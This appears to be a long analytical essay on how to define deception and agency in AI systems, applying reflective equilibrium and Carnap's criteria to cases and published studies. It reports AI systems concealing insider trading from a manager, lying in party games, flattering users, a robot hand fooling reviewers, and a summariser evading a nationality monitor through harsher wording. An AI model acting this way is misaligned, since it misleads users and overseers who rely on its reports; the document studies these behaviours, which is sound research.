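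The achievement function combines the measures, using weights that add up to 1:

Z = w₁·A(C, T) + w₂·S(T) + w₃·F(C | C₀)

For their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set the weights to 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. They don't claim these weights are correct.

The person first chooses the theory that gives the highest Z with their current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because every change raises Z and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. It can still miss the best combination, since the person never changes both at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues call the result a full equilibrium only if no other combination has a higher Z and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

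In one simulation with seven sentences, a person began with four commitments, one of which implied that another was false. The process dropped one of these two and kept the other three commitments, which all followed from a single new principle. From 500 random starting points, 95% of runs ended with the highest possible Z, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When Beisbart and colleagues randomly varied the weights instead of the starting points, the figures were 88% and 65%.

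Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model and three variants on pools of 12 to 18 sentences. The final commitments were usually consistent, but full equilibria were rather rare, and the results depended heavily on the weights. In the variants that don't square the fractions, the commitments in the best state always match the theory exactly if account has more weight than faithfulness, and the best state keeps every initial commitment if faithfulness has more.

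Realistic topics are too large for the original model. One reconstruction of a well-known article about runaway trolleys has 25 sentences, which allows 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) sets of commitments.

### Two theories of deception

A pool of seven sentences is enough to show what the weights do. Three of the sentences are rules:

- **General rule:** anything deceives exactly when it causes a false belief on purpose.
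- **Person rule:** a person deceives exactly when they cause a false belief on purpose.
- **Machine rule:** a machine deceives exactly when its training rewarded it for causing the false belief.

The other four are verdicts on the seller who winds back the odometer, the seller who misleads a buyer with true facts, the clerk who misreads the timetable, and a chatbot. The chatbot's training rewarded it for giving buyers false beliefs about cars, but suppose everyone agrees that it has no purposes of its own. Someone starts out thinking that both sellers and the chatbot deceive and the clerk doesn't, but has no view yet about the rules.

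One candidate theory is the general rule alone. It implies the person rule and the right verdicts on the sellers and the clerk, but it also implies that the chatbot doesn't deceive. The other candidate combines the person rule with the machine rule and agrees with all four verdicts. Suppose the person adopts everything their chosen theory implies, so that account is 1 either way.

| | General rule | Person and machine rules |
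|---|---|---|
| Principles | 1 | 2 |
| Initial verdicts given up | 1 | 0 |
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980 |
| Faithfulness | 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980 | 1 |
| Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | **0.998** | 0.989 |
| Z with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.989 | **0.998** |

The general rule wins when systematicity has more weight than faithfulness. Giving faithfulness more weight reverses the ranking, without any new information about deception. The margins are small because squaring the fractions keeps the penalty for a single departure small.

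The example also shows a flaw in the model. With the original weights, the person rule on its own ties with the general rule if the person stops having any view about the chatbot, because each rule has one principle and requires giving up one verdict. The step-by-step process ends with this result. Someone who wanted a definition for assessing chatbots would get one that doesn't cover them. Freivogel and Cacean trace this kind of problem to the measure of systematicity, which gives every theory with one principle the top score, however little it implies. They considered several replacements, but none met all six of their requirements.

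### What an AI system would have to provide

People would have to agree on the weights before they could use Z to grade an AI system's definition of deception. But the method suggests asking the system to provide, along with its definition, the verdicts it started from, the verdicts it ended with, and an explanation of every change. People who disagree about deception can still check whether the final verdicts are consistent and follow from the definition, and whether the list of changes is complete.

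Without that list, an equilibrium is easy to fake. Brun points out in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts* that someone could pick any theory and accept whatever it implies, or remove the contradictions from their judgements and call what remains a theory. For example, an AI system could define deception as giving an answer that a user complains about, then change all its verdicts to match.

Brun rules out such tricks with two requirements. People must be able to explain why they gave up initial commitments, and the theory must have virtues such as simplicity and broad application. A good explanation might be that people were unsure of a verdict and it conflicted with a much more systematic theory. "The buyer never complained" would not be a good reason to give up the verdict that the odometer seller was deceptive, because few verdicts about deception are firmer.

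The people who ask for the definition should write down the initial verdicts themselves, so that the system can't choose ones that already fit.

They should also be free to change the weights once they see the result. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) warns against equating optimization with reflective equilibrium, because an optimizer has a fixed objective, while people seeking equilibrium revise their principles and judgements. A program that maximized Z would drop the verdict on the chatbot because systematicity has a weight of 0.55, but a person might see the loss of that verdict as a reason to lower the weight.

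### More than one equilibrium

Even people who start with the same commitments and weights can reach different final states. In another of Beisbart and colleagues' simulations, a person began with five consistent commitments. Three followed from one principle and three from a rival principle; one of the five followed from both. Two final states, each keeping three of the original commitments, tied for the highest Z, and the model selected one at random.

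Critics conclude that reflective equilibrium is too permissive to justify anything. Goodman accepted that several systems could be in equilibrium, but denied that this makes every system justifiable. In the simulation, for instance, no available theory combined the two rival principles, because they contradict each other. Brun even welcomes the plurality, much as Carnap accepted that several explicata could be satisfactory. Brun adds that people who start from the same examples of democracy can defend rival accounts of it without talking past each other.

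This is a good reply for philosophers, who can develop both theories and see where each leads. But a regulator who must write one definition of deception into law still needs some other reason to choose. From the records, the regulator could at least see which verdicts each definition gives up, and may find some much harder to defend giving up than others.

### Bad starting points

Suppose a car dealer begins with the principle that sellers never deceive buyers, and accepts everything it implies, including that the odometer seller is honest. The dealer scores 1 on account, systematicity and faithfulness. Z is therefore 1 whatever the weights are, and the process leaves the dealer's principle and judgments unchanged.

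Rawls wanted to keep such judgements out from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view admits only considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the result. This would exclude the dealer's judgement, and probably a company's judgement of its own chatbot. The philosopher David Lewis was more permissive about what people may start from.

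In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) doubt that a general theory of justification can decide which judgements are trustworthy, because trustworthiness often depends on empirical facts. They would instead include theories about the reliability of judgements among the background theories that the final position has to fit. Philosophers call this wide reflective equilibrium. If surveys found that people judge a chatbot more harshly when a story gives it a human name, anyone who accepted that finding would have a reason to discount some of their own verdicts, even if those verdicts were consistent.

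Background theories can help with the dealer too, since plenty of evidence shows that people misjudge cases in which they have money at stake. But the dealer could reject that evidence as well. Wide equilibrium makes a prejudice harder to maintain, because the dealer has to reject more of what other people know, but doesn't guarantee that the dealer will give it up.

### Equilibrium with the wrong commitments

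An AI system might follow the method faithfully and reach equilibrium with its own judgements instead of ours. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies methods for improving a language model's answers without outside correction. It explains the improvement as a search for coherence, measured by the probability the model assigns to all its answers together. One way to increase coherence is to pick a question, have the model answer it again in light of its other answers, and repeat this many times. If the questions were whether particular cases count as deception, the model would keep revising each verdict until it fitted the rest.

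Methods that make a model's answers more coherent have sometimes matched training on correct answers. Qiu and colleagues show that their success depends on how well the model's initial expectations approximate the source of the correct answers. This is encouraging for arithmetic. For deception, that source would be the verdicts of the people who will use the definition. If a model learned mainly from text in which only humans deceive, making its verdicts more coherent could lead it to deny more consistently that chatbots can deceive.

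An obvious remedy is to include people's judgements in the process. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that developers already do something like this. In its comparison, people's ratings of a model's answers correspond to considered judgements, and the written principles that some developers train their models to follow correspond to background theories. Testers who deliberately provoke bad answers reveal conflicts that lead to further adjustments.

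But ordinary training doesn't produce a list of the human judgements that the model overrode. A system that proposes a definition of deception could list them and explain why it overrode each one, and the people who made those judgements could then decide whether they accept the explanations. If the system chose the general rule, for example, it would have to tell them that the chatbot trained to mislead car buyers doesn't deceive anyone, because the chatbot has no purposes. If they still think the chatbot deceives buyers, they haven't reached an equilibrium, even though the system has.

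## Definitions of machine deception put to the tests

Whether the chatbot that learned to mislead car buyers deceives them depends on what deception requires besides a false belief. Four published definitions classify cases like this differently, mainly because only some of them require a deceiver to have intentions.

### The definitions

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take this definition from a survey by the philosopher James Mahon. It is narrower than the effect definition from the section on similarity, because under it the clerk who misreads the timetable doesn't deceive anyone. But it covers more than lies. In an example from *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Jude deceives Jessica without saying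 anything, by hiding the last chocolate bar in his room so that she will think there is none left.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the question by defining deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of its examples is a simulated robot that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball, with human reviewers judging its success through a single camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to have grasped the ball. Under this definition, the robot can deceive the reviewers without knowing that they exist.

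In the same year, Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues published a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. They kept belief and intention but defined both by what an agent would do if circumstances changed. Their framework, structural causal games, represents a situation as a diagram in which arrows connect chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it, a player S deceives a player T about a statement φ if

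1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

T believes φ if T acts as though it had seen that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that φ is false. Roughly, S intends an outcome if S would have been willing to choose a different policy had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

In their example, S is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which it is and either defends or retreats. T sees what S does, but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only a weak army. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and another 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. Suppose T attacks only armies that retreat. A weak S then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. T doesn't attack, but would have if it had seen that S was weak, so T falsely believes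 that S is strong. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points. A weak S therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, and deceives T.

The newest of the four comes from *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, and borrows from biologists' work on animal signals. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

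1. the action benefits the sender, or could do so,
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, and
3. the belief differs from the sender's own, even if it happens to be true.

### Seven cases

The table applies the definitions to seven cases. "If it intends" means someone first has to decide whether the system has intentions. "If training counts" means the answer depends on whether the training process counts as part of the system.

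| Case | Standard | Pattern | Causal-game | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poker program bets heavily on a weak hand, and its opponent folds | if it intends | yes | yes | yes |
| A chatbot invents a reference it doesn't have, and the user believes it | no | no | no | no |
| A chatbot sells more cars by choosing true facts that wrongly suggest a car has never crashed | if it intends | yes | yes | yes |
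| At a user's request, a chatbot plays a guard who lies to the president | no | no | no | no |
| A chatbot praises a bad poem because training rewarded praise, and the poet believes it | if it intends | yes | if training counts | yes |
| A robot hand hovers in front of a ball, and reviewers think it has grasped it | if it intends | yes | if training counts | unclear |
| Coin flips decide whether a system trades on insider information and whether it admits this | no | no | no | no |

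In poker, a player may fold to a bluff while thinking only that the bluffer's hand is likely to be strong. That player has no false belief in the ordinary sense, so the standard definition of deception may not apply even to a human bluffer. By the causal-game definition, the player believes the hand is strong, because they would have stayed in if they had seen the cards.

The flattering chatbot might praise every poem, however the poet reacts. If so, the trained chatbot has no intention in the causal-game sense. But its training would have produced different behaviour if praise hadn't earned approval, so the chatbot and its training together adapt to the poet. The same is true of the robot hand. The signalling definition compares the reviewers' belief with the sender's, and the hand may not have beliefs, so it is unclear whether its signal is deceptive.

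All four definitions exclude the invented reference, but the pattern definition does so for no clear reason. Park and colleagues distinguish such confabulations from deception, but they count a language model as deceptive when it repeats a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, because it is imitating text instead of pursuing the truth. The same imitation can produce an invented reference. They also propose asking whether people would treat the behaviour as deceptive in a human, and most people wouldn't call someone deceptive for sincerely repeating the claim about knuckles.

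In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the chatbot guards classified documents, nobody else knows about a recent incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take this as a sign that the model treated the scene as fiction. They also asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger and newer models mostly judged them much less plausible than prompts from real users, although Smith and colleagues admit that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

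The fictional president ends up with a false belief, so the four definitions exclude the guard only if the victim has to be the user, who knows that the scene is fictional. Anyone who asks an AI system to define deception should therefore check that the definition makes clear whose beliefs count.

The coin-flip system is a thought experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov 2026). With fair coins, the system both trades on insider information and fails to admit it in a quarter of runs. Nothing in it selects silence for its effect on anyone's beliefs, so all four definitions exclude it. But a tester who counted transcripts that look deceptive would report a deception rate of 25%. With coins biased 90% toward trading and 90% toward silence, the rate would be 81%. The example is therefore a better test of how people measure deception than of how they define it.

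### What ordinary speakers say

In an experiment published in 2021 as *Can a Robot Lie?*, the philosopher Markus Kneer asked people to judge humans and robots that misled someone. Participants were willing to attribute an intention to deceive to a robot. They called a robot's statement a lie about as readily as a human's, and blamed the robot about as much.

Philosophers worry that the standard definition excludes machines, but ordinary speakers apparently apply it to them without much hesitation. This result may not extend to a chatbot that flatters everyone, because a story about a robot with a plan may encourage readers to think of the robot as a person.

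*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares measures of deception with people's judgements of dialogues. A new measure, belief misalignment, correlated with those judgements more strongly than four earlier measures did. This is some evidence about which measure to use, but a correlation can't show whether people require an intention to deceive before they call a dialogue deceptive. To test that, researchers would need pairs of dialogues that produce the same false belief, one on purpose and the other by mistake.

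### Ratings on Carnap's criteria

Nobody can calculate an agreement score for these definitions without survey verdicts on all seven cases, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases and on what researchers have done with each definition.

| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | good | fair | fair | good |
| Pattern | fair | poor | fair | good |
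| Causal-game | fair | good | good in small games | poor |
| Signalling | poor | poor | fair | fair |

The standard definition follows ordinary use closely. It isn't very exact, since it gives no rule for deciding whether a machine intends or believes anything, but this gap has led to useful research. Several teams trained programs to detect whether a sentence was true from a language model's internal activity, and some described the results as the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if the model uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then tested whether changing such states changes a model's output.

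The word "systematically" makes the pattern definition inexact, because Park and colleagues set no threshold for it. A chatbot that misleads one buyer in a thousand might or might not qualify. "Some outcome other than the truth" is also very broad, since hardly any AI system is trained only to tell the truth. The definition is useful for grouping risks that call for similar laws, but it supports fewer general statements about how deception works, because bluffing and repeating a misconception have different causes. For example, a detector that compares a model's answer with what the model represents as true could catch a lie, but not a misconception that the model also represents as true.

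The causal-game definition is the most exact. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible starting situation in a small game and reports whether one player deceives the other. They then used the program during training to reject deceptive policies. In both test games, training produced a deceptive player without this check and the best honest player with it. A player trained with an older method, which removes its influence on the other's decision, learned nothing in one game because influencing the other player was the only way to earn points. The games were tiny, and checking every situation may be impossible in larger ones.

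That exactness reduces similarity in some cases. Suppose a chatbot lies about Napoleon's height to a user whose actions will never depend on it. The user would act the same if they knew the truth, so by the causal-game test they have no belief about his height and the chatbot deceives nobody, though most speakers would probably say it deceived the user.

The signalling definition's conditions are too weak, although they look formal. Suppose a chatbot honestly says that a share will probably fall. The user is convinced that it will rise, buys it anyway and pays the chatbot's owner a fee. If the fee counts as a benefit to the chatbot, all three conditions hold, and the honest warning is deceptive under the definition. The conditions don't require the signal to cause the user's belief. Elsewhere, the Peking University survey requires the signal to induce false beliefs, but that conflicts with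 the third condition, which allows the belief to be true.

The survey also suggests three signs that a false statement is part of a strategy: it becomes more likely when it benefits the system more, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. Researchers can test for all three signs, so these may prove more fruitful than the definition itself. The signs would also exclude the warning about the share.

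### Later versions of the formal definition

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that 7 of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Other papers cite both 2023 definitions and then use something slightly different. Ward helped Sahbane and colleagues write their summary of the causal-game definition, so it is a reasonable standard for comparison. Even this summary appears to contain a slip in the army example. The third condition requires that S does not believe it is strong, but the text has "weak".

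Oddly, a weak S in the example satisfies the third condition without acting on the knowledge that it is weak. It defends whether it is weak or strong, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength. A chatbot that gave the same answer whether or not it was true would satisfy the condition in the same way.

Smith and colleagues cite both Park and Ward for a definition of strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief for some purpose. Their definition mixes the two, since Ward's doesn't require a pattern and Park's doesn't require an attempt. It also includes failed attempts, which both original definitions exclude.

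*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the least accurate restatement of Ward's definition, describing it as "intentionally communicating a false belief". By that description, a lie that nobody believes would be deception. The paper's own working definition follows Park in focusing on behaviour, without assuming anything about what a model believes.

The difference affects their main result. They gave 38 language models a made-up transcript of a party game in which the model secretly led one team and the other players demanded to know its loyalty. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only two trials. But the other players existed only in the transcript, so no real player acquired a false belief. The experiment is good evidence that models will lie within a game, but under the standard and causal-game definitions it contains no deception unless fictional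 players can be victims.

### Sixteen models and a missing link

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception in a model's answers to ordinary questions that gave it no reason to mislead anyone. They defined deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

The questions concern who can contact whom. If Lucy can contact Brenda and Brenda can contact Brandon, then Lucy can contact Brandon. Each question lists such facts in random order and asks whether the first person in a chain can contact the last. Half of the questions give the complete chain, and the other half leave out one link. The chains range from 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions of each type and length.

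Wu and colleagues calculated two scores. The intention score measures whether a model does better on complete chains or broken ones:

ρ = ln(share of complete chains answered correctly / share of broken chains answered correctly)

They averaged ρ over normal and reversed wordings, such as "cannot contact", to cancel out any preference for the word "yes". A positive ρ means the model tends to invent connections, and a negative ρ means it tends to miss them. The behaviour score, δ, is based on how often a model gets a long broken chain wrong but then correctly answers a shorter question about the same missing link. They treat the second answer as evidence of what the model believed.

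Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. For most models, the behaviour score and the intention score both grew as the chain got longer, at least until some weaker models started guessing. Models with a high behaviour score also tended to have an intention score far from zero. Wu and colleagues say neither score proves deception by itself, but they consider high values of both strong evidence of it.

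Careless reading could produce the same results. Imagine a model that always recognises a complete chain but overlooks the gap in a broken one with probability p. On the shorter question it always notices the gap. Then

ρ = ln(1/(1 − p)) and δ = p.

If p is 0.2 for short chains and 0.5 for long ones, ρ rises from 0.22 to 0.69 and δ from 0.2 to 0.5. Both scores rise as the task gets harder, although the model never tries to mislead anyone.

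When Wu and colleagues told two models that the user strongly suspected a connection existed, the intention score moved towards inventing connections, but the behaviour score hardly changed. They conclude that the length of the chain is the main influence on the behaviour score. Both findings fit the explanation that the behaviour score measures difficulty.

The experiment provides no evidence of deception under the causal-game definition, because it didn't vary what the user would do with the answer. The signalling definition requires a benefit to the model, which Wu and colleagues didn't show. The pattern definition might include the results if a preference for completing chains counts as an outcome other than the truth. Researchers could therefore describe the same answers as widespread deception or uneven reasoning, depending on the definition they use.

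### Secret numbers and insider tips

Shkolnikov also objects to using a later answer as evidence of an earlier belief. He tested this with a guessing game on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's program filled in this reply, so every run had the same text up to that point. A language model's internal state depends only on the text so far, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked.

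When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten, so repeating the question produced different answers. Other researchers had reported similar changes as drifting beliefs. But when the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on it, and the drift almost disappeared. A tester who heard "3" and then "7" might think the model had lied about its choice, when it had never made one.

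This weakens the inference in Wu and colleagues' study but doesn't refute it. Their models had all the facts about the contacts from the beginning, so a model could have registered the missing link before answering the longer question. To find out whether it did, researchers would need evidence from inside the model at that moment.

Even when a model gives a false answer immediately, that answer may not be the one it assigns the highest probability, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov asked the two models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. Where the sampling rules allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. Some of these false answers came from states in which the model gave the true answer a higher probability, which is a milder form of the coin-flip system.

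His other main experiment uses a stock-trading scenario from 2023, in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. In his version, a trading system called Alpha has already made the trade, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. He measured the probability of the concealing answer as a share of the combined probability of the concealing and truthful answers. Amy knew nothing about the origin of the trade in one condition and had already seen the tip in the other.

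Concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when Amy didn't know than when she did. Of the results here, this comparison comes closest to testing the causal-game definition's condition on intention, because it shows whether the models conceal less when concealment can't fool anyone.

However, the size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wordings, but only 8 and 1 with negative ones. The sentence about what Amy knows also repeats that the merger "was communicated to you before it was public", which is the truthful answer, so it may also have reminded the models of the truth. A follow-up experiment with different wordings was inconclusive.

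Shkolnikov also compared two prompts that gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip. One only stated the goal of keeping the gains and explained that admitting the tip would forfeit them. The other added the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. This raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the models didn't derive the whole tactic from the goal, at least in this scenario.

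He concludes that none of these experiments shows that the model has a deceptive goal of its own. He is right, but his definition of deceit allows the goal to come from outside the model. A con artist's assistant who follows the boss's plan still deceives the victim. The goal's origin matters for predicting whether a model will deceive people in other situations, but it matters much less for deciding whether the model deceived Amy.

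### Choosing by purpose

A company that reports how often its chatbot misleads customers can't use the standard definition until someone decides how to recognise a chatbot's intentions. The causal-game definition is also unsuitable, because the company would have to model each customer's decisions and would miss false beliefs that customers never act on. The pattern definition would work if the company stated in advance how often a behaviour must occur and which outcomes count. It would then include flattery, which matters to customers whatever its cause.

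Researchers who want to detect planned deception from a model's internal activity can't use the pattern definition. Smith and colleagues distinguish a stick insect, whose body misleads predators, from an opossum that plays dead by instinct and a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A detector that works on one kind may fail on another, so its test cases shouldn't mix them. Williams and colleagues add that looking inside a model for deception makes sense only if deception involves something inside it. Researchers with this aim need the standard definition, together with tests like the one with Amy that check whether the model responds to what its audience believes. They could also use the causal-game definition if they applied it only to the finished model, because if training counted, the robot hand would qualify without any plan.

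Someone who trains players in a small game and wants a program to reject deceptive strategies can use only the causal-game definition, because the others aren't exact enough for a program to apply. The signalling definition won't be ready for any of these purposes until its conditions require the signal to cause the belief.

Smith and colleagues describe a case in which two of these purposes conflict. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. A bank regulator should count the summaries as deceptive either way, because they mislead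 whoever relies on them. But a researcher who used them to test a detector for planned deception would first have to find out whether the model had planned it.

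## Definitions of agency put to the tests

Some of the verdicts on machine deception depended on whether a system's training counts as part of the system. The same question affects whether a thermostat is an agent. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, but few people would call it an agent.

### Three definitions

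Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings instead of relying on an observer to draw the boundary. It must actively change how it interacts with those surroundings. It must also do so according to its own norms, which it can fail to meet. Someone with a Parkinson's tremor causes the movements, but they follow no norm, so they aren't agency. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is acting, not the kitten. A bacterium that swims towards food to keep its metabolism going meets all three conditions.

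Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's chance of getting it is

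choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

Now suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. If the mouse learns this and starts choosing left, it passes the test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The earlier definition, which counted anything that maximizes some utility function as an agent, did not exclude rocks.

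The third definition is meant only for AI systems. It comes from *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025), and it requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. Bent then uses five dimensions, including autonomy and learning, to grade the systems that meet these requirements.

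### Four cases

The chatbot in this table has no tools and no memory of earlier conversations. The coding agent edits files, runs tests and keeps notes on its progress.

| Case | Barandiaran and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | only together with its designers | no |
| Bacterium whose metabolism steers it towards food | yes | probably | no |
| Chatbot | no | if telling it about a change is enough | no |
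| Coding agent | no | if telling it about a change is enough | yes |

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. For most systems trained by trial and error, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished system, because it no longer adapts.

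That verdict doesn't seem to apply to language models. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because we can easily tell people when the consequences of their actions change. We can tell a coding agent too. If its instructions say that the test command now deletes files, it will probably stop running that command, although its weights stay the same. A chatbot that learns that its reader knows only French will probably switch to French. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which bases its own definition on this one, accepts such adjustment to context as a form of adaptation, but places it below a human's ability to reflect on a strategy and replace it.

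The bacterium probably passes because its metabolism steers it. If a chemical stopped feeding it, it would probably stop swimming towards that chemical. A bacterium with a fixed response would keep swimming towards it, and only natural selection could change that response in its descendants.

Bent's definition is the only one of the three that separates coding agents from chatbots, as most people who use the word "agent" in the software industry want. But Bent applies the requirements inconsistently. Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they can't learn, although learning isn't one of the three requirements, and accepts a robot vacuum cleaner that can't improve with experience. "Multi-step planning" also needs a threshold, since the vacuum cleaner apparently satisfies this requirement by navigating and recharging itself.

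Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of agency has to capture the word's ordinary meaning and also be precise. These demands match Carnap's criteria of similarity and exactness, and they conflict. Their definition suits biology better than software. A coding agent doesn't meet it because engineers keep the agent running and choose what counts as success. They don't rule out artificial agents, though. Any network of processes could qualify if the processes sustained one another and would run down if separated. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) still ties agency to systems that sustain themselves.

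The definition by Kenton and colleagues has already been modestly fruitful. Earlier researchers had proposed that a recommendation system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that this proposal can fail. If the model learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, which would then change the system's behaviour. By their test, the system would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

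### The argument from frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can say whether a system is an agent only after making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They divide the 2009 definition into four parts and argue that each part requires a choice.

1. **Boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings. But a person who feels their way with a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick. With a program that uses a neural network, someone could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and which behaviour is optimal can depend on this.
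2. **Source of action.** The agent must cause its own actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't, but a bird flapping its wings does. Abel and colleagues use the method of Kenton and colleagues here, and its results depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, for example, the method labels those effects as decisions.
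3. **Goal.** The agent must have a goal. But we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which ones are meaningful.
4. **Adaptation.** The agent must adapt its behaviour to its goal. A program that always turns left at red signs and right at blue ones changes its output when its input changes, so it adapts in one sense. In another sense it never adapts, because its rule stays the same.

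Since an agent must meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

The first step is weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues' definition than against most others. They require the system to produce its own boundary, because if an observer had to draw it, the observer would be another agent, whose boundary would need a further observer, and so on. A bacterium, for example, maintains its membrane whether or not anyone observes it. But they also allow agency at several scales, from metabolism to social habits, so a researcher still has to choose which scale to study.

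As Abel and colleagues say, it also doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed diagram shows two agents, and a coarser one shows a single agent that tries to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate. But they reject a third diagram, which treats the critic as the only agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Researchers can therefore have good reasons to reject a frame even when several acceptable ones remain.

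### Exact once the frame is stated

A definition of agency could be exact once someone states the boundary, the variables, the goals that count and the changes that count as adaptation. In Carnap's terms, these belong to the rules for using the explicatum. Speed is likewise exact once the reference point is stated. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat, and both speeds are objective.

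The comparison with speed is limited because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency and don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame. If one laboratory counts a coding agent's training as part of the system and another doesn't, their results may not be comparable.

People could still check how much a verdict depends on the frame. Suppose each of the four choices has two reasonable options, which makes 16 frames. If a thermostat passes each condition under only one option, it is an agent in one of the 16 frames. A coding agent that passes three conditions under both options, and the fourth under only one, is an agent in eight. A human might be an agent in all 16. These counts depend on which options people consider reasonable.

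Anyone who has to choose one frame must justify the choice on grounds other than the definition. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but suggest comparing how well frames help to predict or explain behaviour. That seems right for engineers. Those who want to know whether a coding agent will get round a restriction tomorrow should study the finished model with its tools, because nobody will retrain it overnight. Those deciding whether to train another model in the same way should include the training in the frame. A court deciding who pays for a loss may need a different frame from either.

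### Measuring goal-directedness

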